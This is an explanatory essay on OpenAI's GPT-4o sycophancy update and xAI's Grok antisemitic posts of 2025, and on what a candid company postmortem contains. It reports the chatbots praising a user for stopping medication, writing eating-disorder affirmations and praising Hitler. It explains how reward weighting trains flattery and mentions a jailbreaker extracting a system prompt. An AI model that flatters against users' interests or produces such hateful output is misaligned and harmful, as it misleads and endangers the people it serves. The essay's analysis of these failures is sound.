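# How OpenAI and xAI explained the GPT-4o sycophancy update and Grok's antisemitic posts of 2025

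## The two incidents and how a chatbot update reaches users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT then began to flatter users and approve of almost anything they proposed, and OpenAI withdrew the new version within days. In July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Adolf Hitler. xAI stopped Grok's replies the same day.

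Each company then published a postmortem, its own written account of the failure, its causes and the changes it would make. People outside an AI company have few other ways to learn how it tested a product, so it matters whether the two accounts corrected what the companies had earlier led people to believe about their testing. To judge that, readers need to know how a company changes a chatbot, which checks a change can go through before it reaches users, and what the two chatbots wrote.

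### Training a new version

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings called parameters. A long first round of training on large amounts of text sets these parameters and produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has no consistent way of responding to people. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves and gives it a consistent way of responding.

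OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two postmortems, gives the clearest public description of how the company trains an update. Staff first train the base model to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people and existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system scores them, adjusting the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

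The scores come from several reward signals that OpenAI combines. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 90% of the total and approval 10%, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.36. If accuracy drops to 40% and approval rises to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62. Training then rewards flattery even though nobody has told the model to flatter anyone. AI researchers call the result sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with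 users at the expense of truth or of the users' own interests.

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each one, its engineers repeat the post-training, often test many small adjustments separately, and then merge the ones they like into a single model. For the April 2025 update, they built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes and kept only the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

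### Testing it

Many of those results come from offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model. OpenAI has such sets for mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and it treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. These tests are easy to repeat and allow exact comparison between versions, but they reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for.

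Safety evaluations have more influence because a bad result can block a launch. In April 2025 they focused mostly on harm that malicious users might attempt with the model's help, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track general progress than to block a release. Models that may be near the limit of what AI can do get an extra check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also go through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.

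Other checks rely on people's reactions. In what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the new model and judge whether its behaviour seems right. The check has no pass mark and is meant to catch what the automated tests miss. OpenAI concedes that it is partly a matter of taste.

An A/B test, by contrast, involves many people and little judgement. The company gives the new version to a small share of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer when they see both, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. These figures measure what people liked much better than whether an answer helped them, since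 a person who hears that a bad plan is brilliant may well press the thumbs-up button and return the next day.

Four OpenAI employees told the Times reporters that, in the A/B test for the April update, users preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The vibe check raised doubts, but OpenAI decided to launch anyway.

### Changing the instructions instead

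A company can also change a chatbot's behavior without further training by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The operator places these instructions ahead of the user's message, and the model processes both every time it answers. An edit can change the very next answer while the model's parameters stay the same.

Small edits can have large effects that are hard to predict. In Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), Alex Mahadevan, who works on AI and media literacy at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond to people. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, the data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall said that language models do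 not precisely understand their system prompts. They are still predicting the next word, and the prompt shifts the prediction.

The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the model that receives it, as the GPT-4o episode showed. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, but a well-known "jailbreaker" (someone who tricks chatbots into breaking their rules) had extracted the text from before and after OpenAI's emergency edit, and the software developer Willison (2025) compared the two versions. The older one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and try to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording was not the cause. The trouble began when the model changed, and other observers noticed that the phrase had been in the prompt long before then.

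Prompt edits and retraining also differ in how a company undoes them. It can replace a few lines of prompt text within hours. To reverse a retraining, it has to put the old model back on all the machines that answer users, which took OpenAI about a day because it wanted to keep the service stable. Prompt edits are also easy to make because a company can technically skip the tests above, though it could run all of them on an old model with new instructions.

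### ChatGPT, 24 to 29 April 2025

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That day Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's two postmortems, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Users complained over the weekend. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote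 them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), a DeepLearning.AI article that cites Bloomberg for the exchange.

Most of these examples reached the press because users posted them, and some of those users were trying to provoke the model, so the examples do not show how often ChatGPT answered this way. The pattern itself is not in dispute, however. OpenAI wrote that the update went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, and that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

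Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. At about the same time, Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post reproduced in VentureBeat's *Ex OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025). On Monday 28 April OpenAI started to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that every user was on an older version by late Tuesday. OpenAI published its first postmortem that day and a second on Friday 2 May. HH had therefore run at full scale for roughly two days before the prompt change, and some users still had it for up to two more.

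Accounts conflict on which model OpenAI restored. The DeepLearning.AI article names a version from 20 November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times name one from late March 2025, which staff called GG. Theirs is the likelier answer, because OpenAI wrote that it had restored "the previous GPT-4o version" and the two reporters had sources inside the company. They also report that Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates covered GG, so the rollback returned users to a model that he had just called too flattering.

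### Grok, 4 to 12 July 2025

Unlike ChatGPT, Grok answers questions publicly on X, where anyone can tag the @grok account under a post and ask it something. Its public replies are usually shorter than 450 characters. People can also use Grok in private. In the summer of 2025, the public account ran on a model called Grok 3.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference in its answers. That weekend, xAI edited the system prompt. The new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The text was public because xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts in May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

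Another change went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, this time in code that runs ahead of the chatbot. xAI later said this change had brought outdated instructions back into use, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's thread. These instructions were different from the lines xAI had published over the weekend, though press reports at the time often treated the two as the same.

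Grok published the posts that made the news on Tuesday 8 July. An X account named Cindy Steinberg had written with contempt about children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok's replies treated the surname as Jewish, tied people with such names to "anti-white" activism, and repeated a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. When asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and when asked why, it described rounding people up and putting them in camps and recommended this as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

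In one of the most widely seen threads, Grok attacked a woman in a screenshot and tagged the Steinberg account as hers, though the account seems to have had nothing to do with her. NPR found what appears to be the video in the screenshot on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the flood.

Michigan Public reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) reproduces an 11 July letter to Musk in which members of the US Congress list the posts by type. The posts include a graphic description of the rape of a named X user and directions for breaking into his home. However, some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget.

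xAI puts the life of the faulty code at 16 hours, which from 11 PM Pacific runs to about 3 PM Pacific, or 6 PM on the US east coast, on 8 July. That fits the press reports reasonably well. Grok seemed to stop giving text answers on Tuesday afternoon and for a while produced only images, until those stopped too; private conversations stayed available, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* noted. Czopek gives Eastern times for two posts from the Grok account that evening. At around 6 PM a post put the earlier messages down to "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". At about 7 PM another announced that xAI was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. The account carries both the chatbot's own output and statements by xAI staff, and a reader could not easily tell which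 of the two the first post was.

xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt on that Tuesday. On Wednesday 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and the same day he launched its successor, Grok 4, which the company had planned before the incident. Late on Friday 11 July xAI apologised and posted its explanation on the Grok account. The account was answering again on Saturday, Dataconomy (2025) reported.

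### A retrained model and a changed instruction

OpenAI shipped a retrained model. The flattery was in the model's parameters, so a new system prompt could only soften it, and OpenAI fixed it by bringing back an older model. xAI says it changed only Grok's instructions. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes xAI's thread, which described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

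That is xAI's own description, and Musk complicated it almost immediately. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a 12 July post in which he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to steer Grok between "woke" answers and "mechahitler" with the system prompt. He said this failed because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the model xAI had trained before anyone gave it instructions.

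## What a candid account of a failure contains

Readers outside xAI could not tell whether the company's explanation of Grok's posts or Musk's was closer to the truth. Most readers of a company's account of its own failure are in the same position, but they can still look at which facts the company offers and whether anyone else could check them.

A candid company volunteers the facts that affected people would want to know, including those that count against it. Those people, rather than the company's engineers or lawyers, set the standard for what the account should include. Medicine has moved towards a similar standard. Cox and Fritz (2016) explain in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* that an older legal standard for what doctors must tell patients was based on the profession's view, while a newer one is based on what a reasonable person in the patient's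 situation would want to know.

### Truthfulness, transparency and apology

Candor requires more than telling the truth, because a speaker can say only true things and still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a standard example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement used to create a false belief.

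A company's account of a failure can be accurate and still mislead. Harrow, an invented firm, sells a phone app that reminds people to take their medicine. An update makes the app send some reminders twice, and some customers take a double dose. Harrow writes that the update passed all 400 automated checks, that the fault affected only older phones, and that engineers fixed it within a day. All of this is true, but Harrow leaves out that two of its testers had reported double reminders a week before the release and that a manager went ahead anyway. Customers who read the statement will conclude that nobody saw the fault coming.

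Harrow has not lied on the usual definition, which requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes its conduct any better. Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them, if everything else is equal. Webber (2023) summarises her argument that both use the ordinary rules of conversation to produce a false belief, and need not differ in intention or outcome. He also reports that Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse. But Cox and Fritz cite Piers Benn and Jennifer Jackson, who hold that lying does more damage to trust in the community. The dispute affects how harshly to judge Harrow, but it makes little difference to Harrow's customers, who believe what they would have believed if the company had denied the warning outright.

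Linden has the same fault in its app but reacts in the opposite way, publishing 600 pages that contain the code, the test logs and the staff's messages. For a year, Linden had told customers on its website that a pharmacist checked every update, but page 412 shows that no pharmacist looked at the last three. Linden never mentions its earlier claim. A journalist who spent a week on the documents might connect that claim with page 412, but most customers will go on believing that a pharmacist checks each update, and some will install the next one for that reason.

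Linden is transparent because it has opened its records to everyone, but it is not fully candid because it has not put the fact that matters where the people concerned can find and understand it. Writing about medical ethics, Cox and Fritz cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that a doctor could never share every detail behind a decision, and add that patients must be able to understand what the facts they receive mean for them. A candid account therefore needs fewer documents than full transparency does, but more explanation.

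A company can apologise without telling anyone what happened, and English law on health and social care treats the apology and the account as separate requirements. The *Care Act 2014* (2014) requires the government to impose a "duty of candour" on providers of health and adult social care, and the law firm Bevan Brittan (2015) dates its start for health service providers to 27 November 2014. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates these providers, reproduces the rule, Regulation 20, in its *Regulations for service providers and managers*. When an unintended or unexpected incident causes serious enough harm, the provider must tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a true account, to the best of its knowledge, of all the facts it knows at that date, explain which further enquiries it thinks appropriate, and apologise. It must then provide a written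 version with the results of any further enquiries. The regulation defines an apology as "an expression of sorrow or regret", so a hospital that apologises but withholds the facts has met only part of its duty.

The comparison with a chatbot company is limited because hospitals owe these steps to an injured patient or the patient's representative, whereas OpenAI and xAI were addressing the public. Regulation 20 also does not expressly require a hospital to say which part of what it told the patient before the incident was wrong.

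### Six questions for the two companies

A reader can ask six questions of any account of a failure, and the later sections apply them to OpenAI's and xAI's accounts. Several of the questions come from engineering practice. Google's *Postmortem Culture* explains how the company's engineers write postmortems, and a later Google chapter of the same title compares a bad example with a good one.

1. Can outsiders check the stated cause? A company can publish the thing it blames, such as a piece of code or a set of instructions, so that others can try to reproduce the failure. It can also publish the result of a trial in which engineers removed the suspected part and changed nothing else. If it merely names a cause, readers have to take its word. In Google's good example, the writers link all the data behind their conclusions.

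2. What did the company know before release? Harrow's statement fails here. If nobody foresaw a fault, the company needs better tests. If testers did foresee it, better tests would have changed nothing, and the company needs a different way of deciding. Google advises its staff to ask whether there were warning signs and why people dismissed them.

3. Who decided to release, and on what grounds? A useful answer gives the decision-maker's role, the evidence that person had, and the reason it outweighed any doubts. "We decided to launch" supplies none of this.

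4. Which earlier assurance was wrong? An assurance is a statement that leads people to believe a product was adequately tested, or a silence that does so in a setting where people expect a warning. A correction identifies the assurance and says in what respect it was wrong. Linden could have written one in two sentences: "Our website said that a pharmacist checked every update. No pharmacist checked the last three."

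5. What remains unfixed? Bringing back the old version of a product ends the immediate trouble, but the gap in testing that let the bad version through may still be there. A candid company describes the gap and says what it is still investigating.

6. Would a broken promise be visible? Google objects to promises built on words like "Improve" and "Make better", because nobody can measure whether the team has kept them. It prefers tasks with a verifiable end state, such as an alert that goes off when more than a set share of machines drop out of service. Harrow could promise to "strengthen testing" and never be caught breaking its word. If it promised to publish every tester's objection alongside each release, customers would notice when the objections stopped appearing.

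"We do not know yet" is a candid answer to any of these questions if it is true and the company later provides the missing information.

### Why a company owes a correction

Linden might reply that nobody needs a review of its old website because it has fixed the app, published its records and apologized. The argument against that reply has three factual premises and one moral premise.

The first premise is that an assurance invites people to rely on it. Linden put the pharmacist on its website so that customers would install updates without worrying. In some settings, silence can also be an assurance. Cox and Fritz imagine two medical students who each need to put a cannula, a thin tube, into a patient's vein for the first time. One falsely says she has done it before. The other doesn't mention that she is a student, and her patient assumes she has experience. Both patients consent on the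 basis of the same false belief. Cox and Fritz report Benn's view that concealment deceives only where people would reasonably expect the speaker to reveal the fact. A patient about to have a cannula inserted would clearly expect to be told. The premise fails where no reasonable person would take the words or the silence as a claim about testing. A company that advertises "Our best app yet" promises very little, so whether something counts as an assurance depends on its wording and setting.

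The second premise is that people go on relying on an assurance until someone corrects it. News of the failure does not correct it, because careful testing misses things too. When Linden's customers learn that an update went wrong, they can easily suppose that the pharmacist overlooked the fault. Some will grow suspicious and discount everything Linden has claimed, but they are guessing and may distrust checks that Linden did carry out. Customers need a statement about the particular assurance to know how far to revise their view.

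The third premise is that only the company has the facts. Customers can test an app, but they cannot see who reviewed it last spring. The premise is slightly too strong, because employees leak information and reporters investigate, as the New York Times did at OpenAI. But such reporting depends on sources who are willing to talk, and readers cannot know in advance whether it will appear.

The moral premise connecting these is that someone who has led others to rely on a claim, learns that it was wrong, and can correct it far more easily than they can should do so. Most people accept this between individuals. A neighbour who says the ice on a pond is safe and then sees it crack has to go back and warn whoever he told. The premise is more open to doubt when applied to a company with millions of customers. Cox and Fritz rest much of their case on the special trust between doctor and patient,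 which a software company cannot claim to share with its users. The argument for correction depends only on the company having invited people to rely on what it said, so it supports a narrower duty than a doctor's. The company must correct what it led people to believe, but this argument alone does not oblige it to tell them everything they might like to know.

The argument also doesn't assume that anyone was dishonest at the start. Linden may have believed its website when it wrote the sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether its later silence would count as deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count allowing a false belief to continue as deception, while others say that a deceiver must supply evidence for the belief. The entry also describes a case similar to that of untested products. Michael has no idea whether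 a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. By the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, Michael has deceived her, although he never believed the bridge unsafe. Whichever definition is right, Linden can't use the common defense of non-disclosure that the silent party merely fails to correct a belief others already hold, because Linden created the belief.

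### The risk of lawsuits

A company's lawyers will object that plaintiffs can quote a correction in court as a confession, and that hostile politicians and journalists can quote it too. Candor can also put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. OpenAI disclosed that some of its own testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, while a rival that keeps such doubts private gives its critics nothing to quote. If readers punish companies for these admissions, companies will make fewer of them.

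Hospitals had the same fear. From July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System admitted fault and offered compensation whenever its own investigation found a medical error. When it found none, it explained why and defended the claim vigorously. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims from before and after the change, using the 1,131 that patients or the hospital raised between 1995 and 2007. The monthly averages changed as follows, with claims and lawsuits counted per 100,000 patient encounters (hospital discharges and outpatient visits).

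| Monthly average | Before | After | Ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.95) |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.58) |
| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 (0.52 to 1.14) |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.66) |

The fall is clear only for lawsuits. Other claims also dropped, but the interval for them includes 1, which would mean no change, so their drop may be chance. The median time to settle a claim also fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

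The study shows that one hospital system admitted its errors without paying more for it, but it cannot show that the admissions caused the savings. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, Michigan had tightened its malpractice law in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years. The hospital's own actuaries had predicted a stable rate of claims, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower, but a forecast is a weak substitute for a second hospital. One of the researchers worked in the health system's risk management department. The share of claims that ended in payment also fell, from 50.5% to 42.8%. This may mean that patients were satisfied with an honest explanation, or that the hospital did not disclose every error, and the data are not enough to tell which.

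Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites Ho and Liu's finding that malpractice payments were 13% lower in US states whose laws keep a doctor's apology out of court. *Breaking the Silence*, a study of Saudi nurses that reviews earlier research, reports that in Pennsylvania, which passed a disclosure law in 2002, disclosed claims settled for much more than undisclosed ones, while the number of claims per admission stayed the same. Disclosure may not have caused the higher settlements, since the severest injuries produced the largest settlements and hospitals may well disclose those most often. Hospitals have remained cautious. In the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, which covers a December 2017 meeting, David Mayer of the US hospital group MedStar Health wrote that programmes of this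 kind were still the exception.

A chatbot company should borrow from Michigan with care. The hospital knew its patients, met them and offered them money along with the facts, and Kachalia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to disclosure without an offer. OpenAI could not do that for each of its hundreds of millions of users. The legal objection therefore still holds as a claim about cost, though nobody has good figures for the size of that cost in this industry. But cost does not weaken any of the premises behind the duty. Linden's customers, for example, rely on the pharmacist just as much when a correction would be expensive.

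The objection does justify some fairness in comparing companies. A reader who counts admissions against a company will rank the firm that hides the most as the best. An unanswered question should therefore count at least as heavily against a company as an embarrassing answer. Law can also help, by protecting apologies in court or by imposing the same duty on everyone, so that the open firm is not the only one disclosing its failures. Regulation 20 takes the second approach. According to CQC's *The duty of candour* (2022), it applies to every provider that the commission regulates.

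### Accounts that come too early

Early explanations are often wrong. Engineers may blame the first fault they find, and a company that rushes to correct an old assurance could withdraw a true claim. On this view, customers are better off waiting for the full investigation.

Waiting to publish an account also causes problems. Google warns that people affected by an outage fill a long silence with guesses. Its bad example came out four months after the incident, and its good one came out within a week. Regulation 20 has a workable solution. The hospital dates its account, reports what it knows that day, lists what it is still looking into, and returns with the results. A chatbot company could do the same, and OpenAI's second postmortem, published three days after its first, followed that pattern at least in form.

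The objection also applies to some parts of an account more than others. Finding the cause of a strange behaviour in a large model can take weeks, so a first account deserves some leeway there. But Harrow did not need an investigation to learn that its testers had complained, because the manager who overruled them already knew. A company can usually find out within days who warned it and what it had promised its customers. If it publishes a provisional cause and later finds a different one, it owes a correction of the first account too, because people will have relied on it.

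### Blameless postmortems

Software engineers deliberately leave names out of postmortems because people who fear punishment hide problems, and the organisation then cannot fix them. Google asks postmortem writers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. It traces the custom to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can kill. Demanding to know who made a decision seems to break this custom.

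A company can explain a decision to release while mostly keeping to the custom of blameless postmortems. Google's own format "clearly identifies the actions that led to the incident", and a decision to release is one of those actions. Harrow could write that the head of product approved the update after seeing the testers' reports, because the automated checks had all passed and a competitor was about to launch. Readers can learn from that sentence without knowing the manager's name. Some roles have only one holder, so "the chief executive decided" identifies a person even without a name. But the custom exists to protect staff from their employer so that they will speak up, which gives a company no reason to be vague with its customers about its decisions.

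Michigan offers some evidence that a hospital can be candid with outsiders while protecting its own staff. The hospital generally settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national register of malpractice payments. It also linked staff reports of incidents to the same programme that admitted fault to patients, which might have discouraged reporting. Reports instead rose from 2,660 in the financial year 2001 to 15,650 in 2008. The rise began before the programme did, so the programme cannot explain all of it, but staff evidently did not stop reporting.

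## OpenAI's admission that testers' doubts were overruled

OpenAI published postmortems on 29 April and 2 May 2025. It disclosed only in the second that its own testers had doubts about the model before release, which is the kind of fact that Harrow left out.

### What OpenAI added in three days

In the first post, OpenAI explained the flattery as a training mistake. It had wanted ChatGPT's default personality to feel more intuitive and to work better across tasks, but it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. As a result, GPT-4o tended to give answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

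OpenAI also said that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. That is true, but it makes the failure sound like a matter of taste. Congratulating someone on stopping their medication is a more serious problem than using a tone they dislike.

In its first post, OpenAI did not say how it had tested the update, who had tried it, or why it thought the update was ready. Willison, the developer who compared the two system prompts, called the post "relatively thin" but found it more notable that OpenAI had put anything about the bug on its news site at all.

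On 2 May OpenAI explained why its review had failed. The offline evaluations had generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the model. Some expert testers, however, had said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as mirroring (copying a user's manner or views) and emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh the good test results against what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It released the update despite those doubts, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

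| Subject | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in training | Too much focus on short-term feedback | Several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal |
| Hands-on testers | Nothing | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Nothing | Users seemed to like the model |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing on whether one existed | None in the release process |
| Decision to launch | Nothing | Launched because of positive signals from users; a mistake |

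OpenAI may have needed those three days to work out the training cause, but, like Harrow, it did not need an investigation to learn of its testers' doubts. Someone who read only the first post would probably have concluded that everyone had missed a training error. They might even have thought OpenAI already tested for sycophancy, since the company promised more evaluations to find "issues beyond sycophancy". In the second post, OpenAI described the first as "initial details" and did not point out what the first had left out.

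Within a week of the launch, OpenAI volunteered that it had overruled its testers' doubts. This was about six months before Hill and Valentino-DeVries published employees' accounts in the New York Times.

### How a thumbs-up can weaken the main signal

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, more recent data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

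As the business-plan example showed, the weights can decide which answer wins, so a company can weaken one signal by adding another. In a second invented example, a user shows ChatGPT a dull short story and asks for an opinion. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the primary signal alone. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins with an average of 0.75 to the honest answer's 0.70, because the primary signal now makes up only half of the total. With these scores, the flattering answer wins once user feedback makes up more than four-ninths of the total, or about 44%.

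The same arithmetic can explain how changes that looked harmless separately did damage together. If user feedback gets only 30% of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, 0.82 to 0.69. A second change that moves 30% of the weight to another signal, one that happens to rate the two answers as users do, would be just as harmless alone. With both changes, the primary signal keeps only 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.64. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

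Training magnifies flattery's lead of 0.05 in the equal-weights case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the effect with an idealised model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training with a reward signal that comes from people's judgements.) In the model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With only two possible answers, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of e^(β × 0.05). If the model flattered one time in five before training, it does so about 40% of the time at β = 20 and about 83% of the time at β = 60. On the primary signal alone, flattery trails by 0.4 and practically disappears at β = 20.

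This can happen only if the model already flatters some of the time, because this kind of training can only amplify answers the model already gives. Shapira and colleagues consider OpenAI's explanation consistent with their mechanism, but describe the evidence linking such training to sycophancy as mostly observational.

The explanation also assumes that users reward flattery, which may not be true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examines three datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was correct. However, when Chatbot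 Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreement grew to 23.4 percentage points. For the same kind of claims in a dataset collected from annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which fits these results well. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings may also be more prone to this problem than many other kinds of feedback. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, and ChatGPT users who click a thumb do both.

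OpenAI did not reveal what its primary reward signal measures or how much weight the new one had. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's first post mentioned such ratings as a normal part of shaping its models, but its second described an "additional" signal that came with this update. The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings indirectly. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the data this way before, since it had been collecting them for years. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guessed that the company had now trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was using its predictions as a reward. Lambert writes about how AI companies train their models, but he had no inside knowledge of this one.

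A third uncertainty is what part the system prompt played. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In its second post, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt only as part of the repair and did not address McLaughlin's remark.

OpenAI hedged its account of the cause throughout, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have" contributed. It reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Such caution is reasonable a week after a launch, but OpenAI did not publish an ablation, which removes one change at a time and would have shown more about the cause.

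### What the testers had complained about

OpenAI revealed less about its testers than a quick reading suggests. It wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers "were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style". The first clause leaves out who failed to flag what, and is consistent with at least three explanations.

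The testers may have looked for sycophancy, found little, and complained about something else. Or nobody may have asked them to look for it. DeepLearning.AI understood the sentence this way in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which states that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style". Or the testers may have noticed the flattery and described it as a problem of tone, which would be natural because a chatbot that starts calling every idea brilliant has changed its tone.

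These readings lead to different judgements of OpenAI. On the first, its staff missed the fault, and OpenAI overruled a complaint about something else when it launched the update. On the second, the company gave its testers the wrong instructions. On the third, the testers caught the fault, and OpenAI discounted their warning because it lacked the right label. The account employees later gave the Times is closest to the third. OpenAI's text does not show which reading is right, though the company could have settled this by quoting two or three of the testers' comments.

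OpenAI also did not say how many testers had doubts, how many had none, or whether anybody asked the doubters for examples. Its wording, that the model "felt" only "slightly" off to "some" testers, makes the warning sound weak. Those may well be the testers' own words, but readers cannot tell.

OpenAI also did not identify who made the decision, writing that "we decided to launch the model". A job title would have shown whether the decision lay with the people who train the model, the people who run ChatGPT as a product, or the chief executive.

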